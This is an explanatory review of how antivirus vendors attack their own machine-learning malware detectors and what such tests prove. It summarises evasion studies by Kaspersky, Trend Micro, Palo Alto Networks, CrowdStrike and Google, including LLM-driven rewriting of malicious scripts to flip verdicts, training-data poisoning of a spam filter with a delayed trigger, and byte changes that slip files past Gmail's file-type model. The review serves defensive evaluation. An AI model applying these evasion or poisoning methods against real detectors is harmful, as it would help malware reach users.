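# What security vendors' red-teaming of their own machine-learning detectors can and cannot establish

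## What is a vendor testing when it attacks its own detector?

Antivirus programs and related security products are meant to stop malicious software, or malware, before it harms a computer. For a long time they relied mainly on signatures, which are patterns that analysts write to match one known piece of malware. Signatures are of little use against a file that nobody has analysed yet, so security companies also train machine-learning models on large collections of malicious and harmless files and apply them to new files. A detector is a machine-learning model that scores a file, web page or connection as malicious or benign.

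Some security vendors attack their own detectors to find weaknesses, and some publish the results. This is called self-red-teaming, after the military practice of having a "red team" play the enemy. The meaning of a result depends on what the vendor attacked, which is often much less than the full product it sells.

### From file to verdict

A Windows program is a file with a fixed layout. It starts with headers that specify how the operating system should load it, followed by sections of code and data. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides a dataset drawn from 1.1 million such files and a simple detector, so anyone can follow the whole process. Its software turns each file into 2,351 numbers, called features, which record things like the file's size, the date in its header, the system functions it imports, how often each byte value occurs and how random the bytes look. The model runs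 these features through 100 small decision trees and adds up their outputs to produce a score. If the score exceeds a threshold the operator chose, the detector labels the file malicious.

Training a detector requires files labelled malicious or benign, and in practice the labels come from other antivirus products. For *EMBER2024*, a successor with 3.2 million files, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it and benign if none did on a later scan. They discarded the rest. A detector trained this way learns the industry's eventual consensus. It is also tested on an easier set of files than it would face in real use. Raff and Nicholas (2020) point out in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* that the disputed files are probably the most important ones, and that leaving them out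 inflates measured accuracy.

### What the threshold does

Two rates describe a detector's performance. The detection rate is the share of malicious items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign items that it wrongly flags. Moving the threshold changes both at once. Suppose the detector from *EMBER* scans 1,000 malicious and 100,000 benign files. At the rates that Anderson and Roth measured, the outcome is roughly this:

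| Threshold | Malicious files caught | Malicious files missed | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (0.1% false positives) | 930 | 70 | 100 |
| Lower (1% false positives) | 982 | 18 | 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold catches 52 more malicious files but raises 900 more false alarms, which increases the share of alarms that are false from about one in ten to slightly more than half. A vendor could therefore improve its detection rate without improving its model. The *False Alarm Test* (2026) by AV-Comparatives, a laboratory that tests antivirus products, calls a high malware score "effortless" for a product with lax rules.

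Even a false positive rate of 0.1% is too high for a product with millions of users. Raff and Nicholas cite a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of applications were unique to a single machine, so a widely used detector will have to classify hundreds of millions of new files. A 0.1% rate would produce 100,000 false alarms for every 100 million benign files. In a study of attacks on its own kind of model, the antivirus company Kaspersky allowed a false positive rate of one in 100,000. At that rate, the model caught only about 60% of the malware in the test collection.

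The threshold also affects how easy a detector is to attack, because an attacker only needs to bring a malicious file's score below it. If the vendor has set the threshold high to avoid flagging benign files, some malicious files will score only slightly above it, and a small change may be enough to evade detection. So a figure for how many files evaded a detector at one threshold may not hold at another.

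### Running the file, or only reading it

The detector in *EMBER* uses static analysis, which judges a file from its contents without running it. This is fast and can stop a program before it runs. However, Anderson and Roth note that static detection is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure gets every case right.

Dynamic analysis runs the program, usually inside a simulated computer, and records which files it changes, which system functions it calls and which servers it contacts. Raff and Nicholas list many problems with this method. Malware can check for signs of a simulation and do nothing harmful if it finds them. It may also do nothing unless a particular application is running or a particular server answers. And a program with *b* yes-or-no branches has up to 2^*b* possible paths, more than a million for just 20 branches, and the analyst can't know in advance which one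 does the harm.

Packing causes trouble mainly for static analysis. Packing a program means compressing or encrypting it so that its contents appear only when it runs. Legitimate developers also do this to shrink their files or to hinder competitors and software pirates, so a detector that treated all packed files as malicious would raise many false alarms. Raff and Nicholas describe a large study in which static models could still distinguish packed malware from packed benign software, provided that the training data properly covered the packing methods and those methods weren't too novel.

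Evasion means changing a malicious input so that a detector lets it through while it still does its harm. Evasion doesn't change the model, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. The need to preserve the harm makes evasion harder for malware than for images, the subject of most early research, because a program may not run if the wrong bytes are changed, while a little noise leaves an image intact. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that methods borrowed from images can produce results that are infeasible in security settings.

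Malware can also get past detectors without any algorithm aimed at a particular model. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first, and tested their own detector on them. Its score fell from 0.997 on ordinary test files to 0.572, where 1 means that the detector ranks every malicious file above every benign one. Some of the drop occurred because the test included nearly fifty times as many benign files as hard malicious ones. But that imbalance can't explain most of it, because the detector still scored 0.899 on malware from families absent from the training data, even though malicious files made up a smaller share of that test.

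### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of evading a detector depends on how much the attacker knows about it, and NIST classifies attacks by that knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows part of it, such as the features it uses. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees little more than the model's verdicts. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and treats white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case.

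How much an attacker can learn about a commercial detector depends on where the software runs. According to Kaspersky, if the model is installed on the customer's machine, anyone who can reverse-engineer the program can inspect it. If the machine only computes the features and sends them to a model on the vendor's servers, an attacker can learn the features but not the model. If both steps happen on the vendor's servers, the attacker can see almost nothing. The vendor always starts with white-box access to its own detector, so it has to pretend to know less if it wants to test an attack with less access.

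### The product around the model

A commercial product combines many detectors with other components. Microsoft's documentation for its Defender antivirus lists small models on the customer's machine that return a verdict within milliseconds, along with hand-written rules and an emulator that unpacks files. Other components monitor a program's behaviour after it starts. In the cloud, larger models examine suspicious files, a sandbox runs them, and reputation services check where they came from. Human analysts may come last. Kaspersky, for example, sends them ambiguous cases.

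AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the layers add. In March 2026 the laboratory tested 20 consumer products on 10,000 recent malware samples. It scanned the files without an internet connection, scanned them again with one, and then ran whatever the scans had missed. On average the products detected 91.2% of the samples offline and 96.8% online, and they prevented or reversed the harm in 99.79% of cases. The average product therefore missed about 880 samples offline and 320 online, and failed to protect against 21.

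However, these samples were widespread, and nobody had altered them to beat a particular product. Against an attacker who prepares, the value of a second layer depends on whether it misses the same files as the first. Suppose a static model and a behaviour monitor each miss 10% of an attacker's files. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of the files get past both, but if they miss the same files, 10% do. There is some reason to hope that the failures are unrelated, because changing the unused parts of a file doesn't alter what the program does when it runs. There is less reason to hope for this with two static models that use similar features. Different brands can also share an engine. Eight of the 20 products that AV-Comparatives tested contain one from another company or brand.

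A component test attacks one model alone, so it measures only the first of those 10% figures. A whole-product test attacks the product with all its layers. Kaspersky attacked a model similar to one in its product, fooled it most of the time, and added that such confusion "will not, by itself" make its products miss malware. Both claims can be true, but the experiment supports only the one about the model.

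### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When a vendor writes up an attack on its own detector, any of these may be on offer:

- This model can be fooled.
- This model is now harder to fool.
- This product stops attacks.
- Customers are safe.

A few working examples are enough to show that a model can be fooled, but showing that it has become harder to fool requires a comparison, and the result depends on the attacker. NIST describes a history of published defences that looked sound against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. It recommends testing against an adaptive attacker, one who studies the defence and changes tactics in response.

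A model that is harder to fool may not leave customers better off. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) separate a model's robustness from the security of the system around it, and work out when robustness is worth having. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the hardened model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The ordinary model then has an error rate of 1 − *A* + *Ap*. If hardening lowers accuracy by *z*, the hardened model has an error rate of 1 − *A* + *z*, so hardening is worthwhile only if *z* is smaller than *Ap*. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, hardening must lower accuracy by less than 0.95 of a percentage point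 to be worthwhile. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. Raff and colleagues note that a successful attack can cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary mistake, which would justify a larger loss of accuracy.

Finding out whether a product stops attacks requires testing the whole product, which testers haven't always done. Prince (2010), in *AV Testing Body Approves New Guidelines for Anti-Malware Products*, reported new guidelines from an industry body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which complained that some tests switched off part of the product. Microsoft advises buyers to run one test without human analysts and a separate one with them, since otherwise a good result may be due to the analysts and not the software.

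Customers' safety also depends on what attackers send and on whether the product is up to date and connected. One product in the March test detected 88.2% of samples online but 56.1% offline. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) cautions that a score of 100% means only that a product blocked the widespread samples in that test. By contrast, Microsoft's page links "consistent top scores in industry tests" to "more customers protected" in a single sentence and offers no evidence for the link.

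### Who controls the evidence

Sources of evidence about detectors differ in who picks the target, who sets the method and who decides whether to disclose the result.

| Source | Target | Method | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Rival vendor | Rival | Rival | Rival |
| Outside researcher | Researcher, where access allows | Researcher | Researcher |
| Test laboratory | Laboratory, with some say for vendors | Laboratory, often under a shared industry standard | Laboratory |
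| Record of real attacks | Attackers | Attackers | Whoever notices, often a vendor |

A vendor can examine its own model more closely than anyone else can, but it can also choose not to publish a bad result. Its tests don't cover other vendors' models. Kaspersky, for example, had no access to those and could only presume that they were vulnerable too. A rival that attacks a competitor's product is outside that competitor's control, but it has its own product to sell. Academics mostly lack that motive, but Joyce and colleagues write that they can't reasonably get enough recent, well-labelled files.

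Test laboratories come closest to an independent test, one whose target, method and publication the vendor does not control, but they aren't fully independent. Many of them follow a standard from AMTSO, whose board is drawn from both testers and vendors. AV-Comparatives tested some vendors' free products instead of their paid suites at those vendors' request. But a vendor's participation doesn't seem to be necessary for a test. AMTSO's *MRG-Effitas July 2026 360 Degree Consumer Assessment and Certification* (2026), the public entry for one laboratory's test, lists Avast and Norton as participants and six other vendors only as "included".

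Attackers choose the target and the method only in real attacks, and the record of those attacks includes only the ones somebody noticed. Joyce and colleagues could identify their 6,315 hard files because antivirus products eventually detected them. A malicious file that every product kept missing would have entered the dataset as benign.

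## What have vendors published about attacking their own detectors?

The main published examples of vendors attacking their own detectors come from Trend Micro, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Kaspersky and Google. Most are company blog posts, and they vary widely in how much they disclose. Kaspersky's 2021 post on its malware detection is one of the fullest, but there, as in several of the others, the company attacked a model resembling the one in its product rather than the product's model itself.

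### Kaspersky's malware experiment

For this study Kaspersky trained a neural network on about 300 million Windows programs, half of them malicious. The network used static analysis of features such as a file's header values, byte statistics for each section, and text strings. At the strict threshold mentioned earlier, it caught about 60% of the malware.

In the white-box attack, the researchers calculated how a small change in each feature would affect the network's score, and used this to lower it. They allowed only changes an attacker could make by adding material to a file, because additions rarely break a program. The attack hid about 89% of the files the network had originally caught. Out of 1,000 malicious files, the network would catch about 600 before the attack and 66 after.

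The attack didn't depend on any one type of feature. Changing only the strings removed detection for 80% of files, and changing only the section statistics did so for about 73%. But the changes did have to suit the file. When the researchers averaged the successful additions into a single one and applied it to every file, only 17% escaped detection, and a small set of averaged additions raised this to 25–30%. (Outside researchers had found a universal addition for another company's product, Cylance's, in 2019.)

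Kaspersky then tried a gray-box attack, in which the attacker knew the features and could scan files with the product. The researchers trained substitute networks of different sizes on a fresh collection of files, attacked the substitutes, and tried the results on the original network. This worked about as well as the white-box attack and sometimes better, though it took more steps. The same team designed the original and the substitutes, so the substitutes may have been more like the original than an outsider's would be.

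Two published defences failed outright. One trains a second network on the scores of the first, and the other adds random noise to the training data. A third defence scores each file several times with parts of the network randomly switched off, on the theory that the scores of modified files vary more. It flagged half of the modified files, along with about 10% of unmodified malware. Kaspersky gives no figure for benign files, so readers can't tell whether the check would meet the company's strict standard for false alarms. Kaspersky also describes networks in which adding anything to a file can only raise its score. Such a network would block this attack by design, but Kaspersky reports no test of one and no estimate of how much it would reduce ordinary detection.

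The attack operated on the numbers that describe a file. Kaspersky doesn't report running the modified programs to check that they still did harm, or scanning them with its complete product. It argues that the other layers would still catch them, but supports this only with a list of those layers.

### When the target is a stand-in

Kaspersky introduces the study as an attack on "our product anti-malware neural network models", but later describes the network it attacked as "similar to our product model". Later accounts omit this distinction. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists the target as "Kaspersky's Antimalware ML Model" in *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the same model as the affected system. An article in Kaspersky's magazine also describes the team as attacking "their own malware detection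 model". These accounts all go back to a single experiment on a stand-in for the product model, so they are not separate confirmations.

The two Palo Alto Networks cases in the catalogue have the same problem. One concerns a detector for command-and-control traffic, the messages that pass between malware and the server directing it. The company's researchers built a model from a published academic design and trained it on data similar to their production model's. The original text of the case, in *added palo alto case-studies* (keithmanville, 2020), reports that they used about 33 million benign and 27 million malicious packet headers, and that the model caught about 99% of malicious traffic at a false positive rate of about 0.01%. The model was more than 99% confident that known malicious traffic was malicious. The researchers then altered malicious headers and queried the model repeatedly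 until it was more than 80% confident that the altered traffic was benign. They don't say how many headers they altered or what share succeeded, and they tried no defence.

MITRE lists the target of this attack as "Palo Alto Networks malware detection system", and AVID repeats the label. But the detailed steps in MITRE's entry, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*, describe the trained model as "a proxy for the target model". A later step mentions evading "the ML-based spyware detection model", which could mean either the proxy or the real detector, though the case summary suggests it means the proxy.

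The other Palo Alto case is even further removed from a product. Some malware generates long lists of web domain names and tries them until one connects to its controller, and detectors try to recognise such names. The researchers tested a publicly available model on about 50 million generated names from 64 malware families, then ran their attack on the 16 families in which it had detected more than 70% of names. One small change to each name brought detection below 25% in all 16. None of the figures in keithmanville's text concerns a Palo Alto detector. That text has no field for a target, but the current MITRE entry does, and it reads "Palo Alto Networks ML-based DGA detection module" (DGA stands for domain generation algorithm). AVID copied that too. The researchers also wrote that the change could evade almost all detectors of this type, although they report results for only one.

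A vendor can test a stand-in for its own detector and say clearly that it is one. In 2019 David Elkind, a data scientist at the security company CrowdStrike, used the public files and features from *EMBER* to test a way of hardening neural networks. During training he paired each file with a copy that had random text added to the end, and penalised the network when its internal representations of the two differed. The hardened networks caught more of the padded malware than an ordinary network at every penalty strength he tried, although too strong a penalty made them worse in general. He tested only this kind of change, and others he tried produced files that the feature software could not read. Elkind states that his results "do not have any bearing" on CrowdStrike's own models, because those use different data and features.

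Attacking a stand-in model supports some claims about the production detector better than others. Kaspersky's gray-box result is a good reason to think that models with the same features share weaknesses, so an attack that beats a close copy probably has a counterpart that beats the original. It is harder to say how often the same modified files would fool both. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, measured this for a Google model that identifies file types. With ten bytes changed, their files fooled the copy they were designed to attack about 90% of the time, but fooled another copy, which differed only in the randomness of its training, 35% of the time. Kaspersky's and Palo Alto's stand-ins differed from the production models by more than that, and neither company reports trying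 its modified samples on the production models.

### Attacks guided by the detector's own answers

Trend Micro's 2018 post *Making Machine Learning Systems Robust for Security* reports a black-box search, in which the attacker can't see inside the model but can submit altered files and observe the results. A program made altered versions of a malicious file, kept the most promising ones and altered them again, while a sandbox checked that they still ran. About one altered file in 60 ran and went undetected when the program had access to the detector's scores, compared with one in 500 when it had only verdicts. Trend Micro concluded that vendors should hide the score.

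Trend Micro's other figures suggest that hiding the score helps less than this comparison implies. Without scores, about 3% of the altered files were undamaged and 7% went undetected, which gives a success rate of about one in 500. But when the researchers restarted from a successful file, about half of the new versions went undetected, and the success rate rose to 1.5%, or one in 67, nearly as high as with scores. Hiding the score therefore makes the first success much harder to achieve, but later ones only slightly harder. Trend Micro doesn't name the system it attacked or give a false positive rate, and it describes only one starting file. It also gives no measurements for its other recommendations, which include logging suspicious queries, sending false answers to anyone who seems to be probing the system, and retraining on the altered files.

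In December 2024 Palo Alto Networks published a larger experiment of this type on one of its own models. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, from the company's threat research group, Unit 42, describes an attack on a deep learning detector for malicious JavaScript. A language model rewrote each malicious script in several ways, and a program kept the version that lowered the detector's score most. A separate tool simulated the scripts and discarded any version that behaved differently from the original. On a few hundred scripts, the attack changed the verdict from malicious to benign 88% of the time. The attacker saw the exact score after every attempt, information that Trend Micro had advised vendors to hide.

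Unit 42 also uploaded one rewritten script to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many companies' scanners. Thirteen vendors had flagged the original, but none flagged the rewritten version, even four days later. This is only one script, and Unit 42 gives no average for the rest. Kaspersky had earlier criticised academic work for relying on VirusTotal, because a result there doesn't show how well an attack would work against the leading products, or against their machine-learning parts in particular.

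### What vendors gained by retraining

Vendors usually go on to add the successful attacks to the training data. Unit 42 took phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, generated 10,000 rewritten versions, and retrained its detector on them. Detection of real malicious scripts from 2022 and later rose by 10%. Because the test scripts were real and newer than the training data, the gain can't come from the detector matching its own training examples. Unit 42 suggests that the retrained model may be less sensitive to superficial changes.

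Unit 42 doesn't give the detection rate it started from or the false positive rate, and "10%" could mean percentage points or a tenth of the old rate. It also doesn't report running the rewriting attack again on the retrained detector, so nobody outside the company can tell how far the 88% fell. The number in the title of The Hacker News' *AI to Generate 10,000+ Malware Variants* (2024) appears to be the size of Unit 42's training set, but the 88% came from the few hundred scripts.

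CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) is also mainly about retraining. The company describes an automated system that can generate millions of altered malware samples, including working programs, for training its detectors. It reports "an increase of 19% in retention of malware samples at high confidence levels", which seems to mean that the retrained model still detected more of the malware with high confidence after alteration. The post doesn't give a starting figure or define high confidence. If the old model had retained 50% of samples, a 19% increase could mean 59.5% (a relative increase) or 69% (an increase in percentage points).

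The other result is a detection rate that rose from 80% to 90% as CrowdStrike added more altered samples to the training data, which would halve the number of missed files. CrowdStrike held the false positive rate fixed, so the gain didn't come from lowering the detection threshold. It reports a similar improvement across a wide range of false positive rates, but doesn't state the rate it used for this result. It calls the 80% "experimental" and measured it on a subset of data selected to resemble real-world samples, without explaining how it chose the subset or whether it included altered files. The post also omits how often the attacks beat the detector, before or after retraining, and what the simulated attacker knew. Readers can tell that retraining helped on some test, but not how hard the resulting detector is to evade.

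Some publications report no results. In an undated post, Unit 42 describes a detector for the control traffic of a popular attack framework. The company trained it on real traffic and simulated evasion attempts. The post calls the system "extremely effective" and presents the problem of adversarial attacks as solved, but gives no detection rate or false positive rate. *We Attack Our Own Models First* (2026), from the email security company Abnormal AI, claims that engineers spend weeks trying to defeat each detection model before release, but names no model, attack or finding. Two MITRE entries from 2020 in the ATLAS catalogue cover Microsoft teams attacking Microsoft systems, neither of them described as a malware detector. The entries give the aim of each exercise but no outcome.

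### Poisoning a spam filter

Kaspersky's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes an attack on a detector's training data, whereas the attacks so far change a detector's input. The target is a network in the company's spam filter that holds back suspicious emails until the filter has newer rules to check them against. The network trains on technical headers from customers' emails, and the rest of the filter labels this data automatically. An attacker might train the network to hold back another company's genuine mail by sending spam that imitates that company's headers. In this gray-box scenario, the attacker knows the features and how Kaspersky collects its data.

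The researchers added forged entries directly to the data and retrained the network. A simple version of the attack needed about 5% of the training data. If the training set held 100 million emails, an attacker would have to send more than 5 million, which Kaspersky expects its monitoring would probably detect. A version that linked the forged entries to a particular date needed only 0.1%, or 100,000 emails for a training set of that size. In both cases the standard measures of accuracy barely changed, so the poisoned model could have passed its tests and gone to customers.

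Kaspersky then developed a check that compares how the old and new models score legitimate mail. It caught these attacks but missed a version designed to take effect a year later, because the model behaves normally until then. For that case, the company could only recommend auditing the data. Vendors rarely publish failures of their own new defences. However, the researchers inserted the forged entries directly, so they did not test whether an attacker could get that many past the company's controls on training data.

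### An attack on Gmail

Google's study is the only one of these publications to report getting malware through a complete system in public use. Scanning every email attachment with every available tool would be too slow, so Gmail first looks for signs of known malware. A model called Magika then helps to identify the file type, and Gmail passes the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika doesn't judge whether a file is malicious, but if it mistakes a PDF for something else, Gmail may send the PDF to a scanner that isn't equipped to find the malware in it. Google had publicly released the same Magika model that Gmail was using, so any attacker could have had white-box access.

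Nasr and colleagues, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, tested 1,130 files of 113 types. Changing five bytes made Magika misclassify files about 90% of the time. Some of these changes could have made the files unusable, so the researchers repeated the attack on seven common formats, changing only bytes the files did not need to work. They then needed 13 bytes to reach 90%. The numbers are so small partly because Magika examines only 1,536 bytes of any file, whatever its size.

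Those percentages describe Magika alone. The only evidence about Gmail as a whole is one malicious PDF that reached an account the researchers controlled. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed. To avoid Gmail's other file-type checks, they also had to send it in an unusual form that might make some recipients less likely to open it. Nasr and colleagues don't say how many attempts they made, or state clearly whether Gmail had blocked the same PDF before they changed it. Their abstract reports the 90% figure and the malware delivery in one sentence, so a quick reader could mistake 90% for the success rate against Gmail.

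The work on defences is more thorough than in any of the blog posts, because the researchers tested most of the defences against an attacker who knew how they worked. They assumed that Google would keep a private version of Magika in Gmail and leave the public one available. Retraining the private version cut the attack's success rate to the 35% mentioned earlier, but an attacker who trained many substitute models could regain most of the lost success. Secretly changing which parts of a file the model examines also failed, as the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when the attacker used enough substitutes. Training on attacked examples gave some protection but reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the model was protected against ten-byte changes, and to below 90% when it was protected against fifteen-byte changes.

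The defence that worked best, which Google put into Gmail, scrambles the input with a secret key before the model processes it. An attacker who had trained 512 substitute models and could change 50 bytes still succeeded about 20% of the time. The drop from 90% to 20% is partly due to a change of attacker, because the 90% figure is for someone with the exact model and the 20% figure is for someone without the key. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access, or with a large budget for querying the live system, could still get through. Their assurance that none of the attacks they describe "remain effective" against Gmail is therefore stronger than their measurements support. The Gmail team gave permission before the test and approved the publication afterwards.

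### The publications compared

Only Kaspersky's malware study and Palo Alto's traffic case give a false positive rate for the model under attack. In the table, "stand-in" means the vendor attacked a model other than the one in its product.

| Publication | System attacked | Attacker's knowledge | Main result | Defences | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro, 2018 | Unnamed | Black-box, with and without scores | 1 in 60 altered files succeeded with scores, 1 in 500 without | Several advised, none measured | Name of system, false positive rate |
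| CrowdStrike, 2019 | Stand-in on public data | Black-box, repeated random changes | Hardened networks caught more altered malware | Special training helped | Other kinds of change |
| Palo Alto traffic case in MITRE, 2020 | Stand-in on similar data | Black-box, repeated queries | Altered traffic passed as benign | None | Success rate |
| Palo Alto domain-name case in MITRE, 2020 | Stand-in, a public model | General change, not fitted to one model | Detection fell from over 70% to under 25% in 16 families | None | Any test of a Palo Alto model |
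| Kaspersky, 2021 | Stand-in similar to product model | White-box and gray-box | 89% of detected files escaped (white-box), with similar gray-box results | Two failed, one partly worked | Test of the whole product |
| CrowdStrike, 2023 | Own classifiers, not specified | Not stated | Detection rose from 80% to 90% | Retraining helped | Evasion rate, false positive rate |
| Unit 42, 2024 | Own JavaScript detector | Black-box with exact scores | 88% of verdicts flipped | Retraining raised later detection by 10% | Repeat attack, false positive rate |
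| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Gmail's file-type model, plus one test of Gmail | White-box, then substitutes | 90% misled with 13 bytes | Secret key cut success to 20% with 50 bytes | Success rate against all of Gmail |
| Abnormal AI, 2026 | Own models, not specified | Not stated | None given | None described | All figures |
| Kaspersky, undated | Own spam-quarantine model | Gray-box, poisoning | 0.1% of training data was enough | New check missed the delayed attack | Whether forged data would get in |
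| Unit 42, undated | Own traffic detector | Not stated | None given | Retraining, with no figures | All figures |

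## What can a vendor's own test prove?

A vendor that gets one altered malicious file past its detector has proved that the detector has a weakness. Anyone with access can check the file, and later detections do not undo the finding. A vendor that searches and finds nothing has learned much less, because the detector may have no weakness of that kind or the vendor may have searched in the wrong place.

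In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues that a failure can show that a computer system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. A system with no known vulnerability may have one that nobody has found yet. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner make the same point about defences for machine-learning models in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). An attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

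A failed search for evasions proves little, especially if the attack program is weak. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reviews a comparison of three attack programs that had similar amounts of time to evade the public *EMBER* detector. The programs succeeded on 74%, 77% and 99% of files. A tester with only the weakest program would have concluded that about 26 files in 100 could not be disguised, although the strongest program failed on only one or two.

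A vendor can get a firmer result by testing against a stated goal, such as catching 95% of files altered in five listed ways. The test can show whether the detector meets that goal, but it can't show that meeting the goal is enough to keep attackers out. A single successful attack from outside the list would show that it isn't. Mathematical proof has a similar limit. The networks that Kaspersky described but didn't test would stop an attacker from hiding a file by adding to it, but that guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who changes or removes existing content.

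### What 300 failed attacks are worth

Failed attacks do provide some evidence, and under certain conditions a tester can calculate how much. Suppose the tester draws *n* attacks at random from a large collection, and a share *p* of the collection would succeed. The chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a complete failure, set that chance to 5%:

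(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If all 300 attacks in a test fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the attacks in the collection would work. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to doctors because surgeons were reporting new kinds of operation with no deaths or complications.

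A 1% success rate can be enough for an attacker, who can keep trying. At that rate, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Trend Micro's attack without scores succeeded about once in 500 attempts. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, a tester who stopped after 300 would have had a 55% chance of seeing no successes.

The rule also requires an accurate *n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing medical evidence, advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how thorough the search for harm was, as well as how many patients took part. In Trend Micro's experiment, only about 3% of the altered files still worked. At that rate, 300 altered files would include about nine real attacks, and if all nine failed, that would still be compatible with a true success rate as high as 28%. Testing 300 versions of a single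 malicious file also reveals little about other files. And the count has to include every attempt, which outsiders can't check if the vendor publishes only some of its results.

### Why the bound fails against a real attacker

Even with an honest count, the rule assumes that attacks arrive at random from the collection the tester used, but attackers choose which attacks to use. Suppose that 0.5% of alterations of some kind always fool a detector and the rest never do. A tester who tries 300 at random will miss all the successful ones about 22% of the time, and will then report that at most 1% of alterations work. This is true, but an attacker who learns which alterations belong to the 0.5% can use one of them every time and always succeed.

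The attacker may also use a kind of alteration that wasn't in the collection. More trials from the same collection don't help, because 3 million failures with one kind of attack give no upper bound on the success rate of another.

A vendor can try to imitate a real attacker by searching for alterations that evade the detector instead of sampling alterations at random. This is usually a better test, but if the search fails, nobody can calculate a margin of error for the result. Its value depends on the searchers' skill and effort, which are hard to judge from a blog post.

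### Kaspersky's 89%

Kaspersky's white-box test found a weakness, so none of these problems undermines its result. The 89% covers only files the network had caught before the attack. After the attack, the network missed about 93 of every 100 malicious files, including about 40 it would have missed anyway.

The 89% probably understates what this kind of attack could do to the network. Kaspersky's gray-box attack sometimes did better than its white-box attack, which shouldn't happen if both are as strong as possible, because someone who knows the whole model can do anything that someone with partial knowledge can. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the signs that a white-box attack has got stuck. A better search might therefore have left fewer than 7 files. But Kaspersky doesn't report running any altered programs, so the share of working malware that could escape might be lower.

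### CrowdStrike's rise from 80% to 90%

CrowdStrike claims an improvement, which is harder to interpret. The company cut misses from 20 files in 100 to 10 on the sample it chose.

The implications for an attacker depend on which attacks, if any, the test included. CrowdStrike calls the altered files it added to the training data "out-of-sample", but doesn't say whether the test included any *kind* of attack that was absent from training. If the same programs generated the altered files for training and testing, the detector may mainly have learned to recognise those programs' output.

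In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) trained a Windows malware detector against a white-box attack, which changed the numbers that describe a file, and a black-box attack, which altered the program itself. Training against the white-box attack cut its success rate from 100% to as little as 3.2%, and training against the black-box attack cut its success rate from 13% to 5.1%. Neither kind of training protected against the other attack. A vendor that tested each defence only against its matching attack could report both improvements accurately and still have a detector that was easy to fool.

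*REPLICANT* (2026), however, found that malware detectors trained on varied examples, collected while an attack program was still learning what worked, also resisted a different attack that wasn't used in their training. The paper attributes this to the diversity of the examples, since training on the second attack's examples didn't generalise as well. CrowdStrike's system combines many kinds of alteration, so it might get a similar benefit. CrowdStrike could check by leaving some kinds out of training and testing on those, but it doesn't report doing so.

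The company's 19% increase in "retention" is even harder to interpret because it has no stated baseline. It could mean that the detector missed about 2% fewer of the altered malware samples (if retention rose from 10% to 11.9%, a relative increase of 19%) or 95% fewer (if it rose from 80% to 99%, an increase of 19 percentage points).

### What insiders can do better

Outsiders often have to develop attacks on a substitute for the detector they want to test, and the results can mislead them. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, found that malware altered to fool one detector was generally less effective against others. Košťál and Jureček describe an attack program that trained on a public detector and fooled it 54% of the time, but fooled commercial products only 2% of the time on average. Another program reduced the median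 number of products that flagged a file from 54 to 26 out of 65, while random changes reduced it to 16. An outsider who relied on either program could easily have overestimated the products. A vendor can attack the real model, although Kaspersky and Palo Alto Networks gave up some of this advantage by attacking substitutes.

Insiders can also test the model separately from the rest of the product. For its gray-box attack, Kaspersky labelled the substitute models' training files once with a full product scan and once with only the original network's verdicts. A customer or an attacker normally sees only the combined verdict and has to guess which component produced it. Kaspersky could also trace which features had lowered a file's score, which helps a developer decide where to start on a fix.

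Access to a company's data allows comparisons that outsiders can't make. In *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, including a researcher from the security company FireEye, tested versions of a network trained on public data and on a private collection more than ten times larger. The additional data made little difference to how well the network resisted attack, and the network's design mattered more. Without the private collection, a reader might reasonably have assumed that a company's larger dataset would solve the problem.

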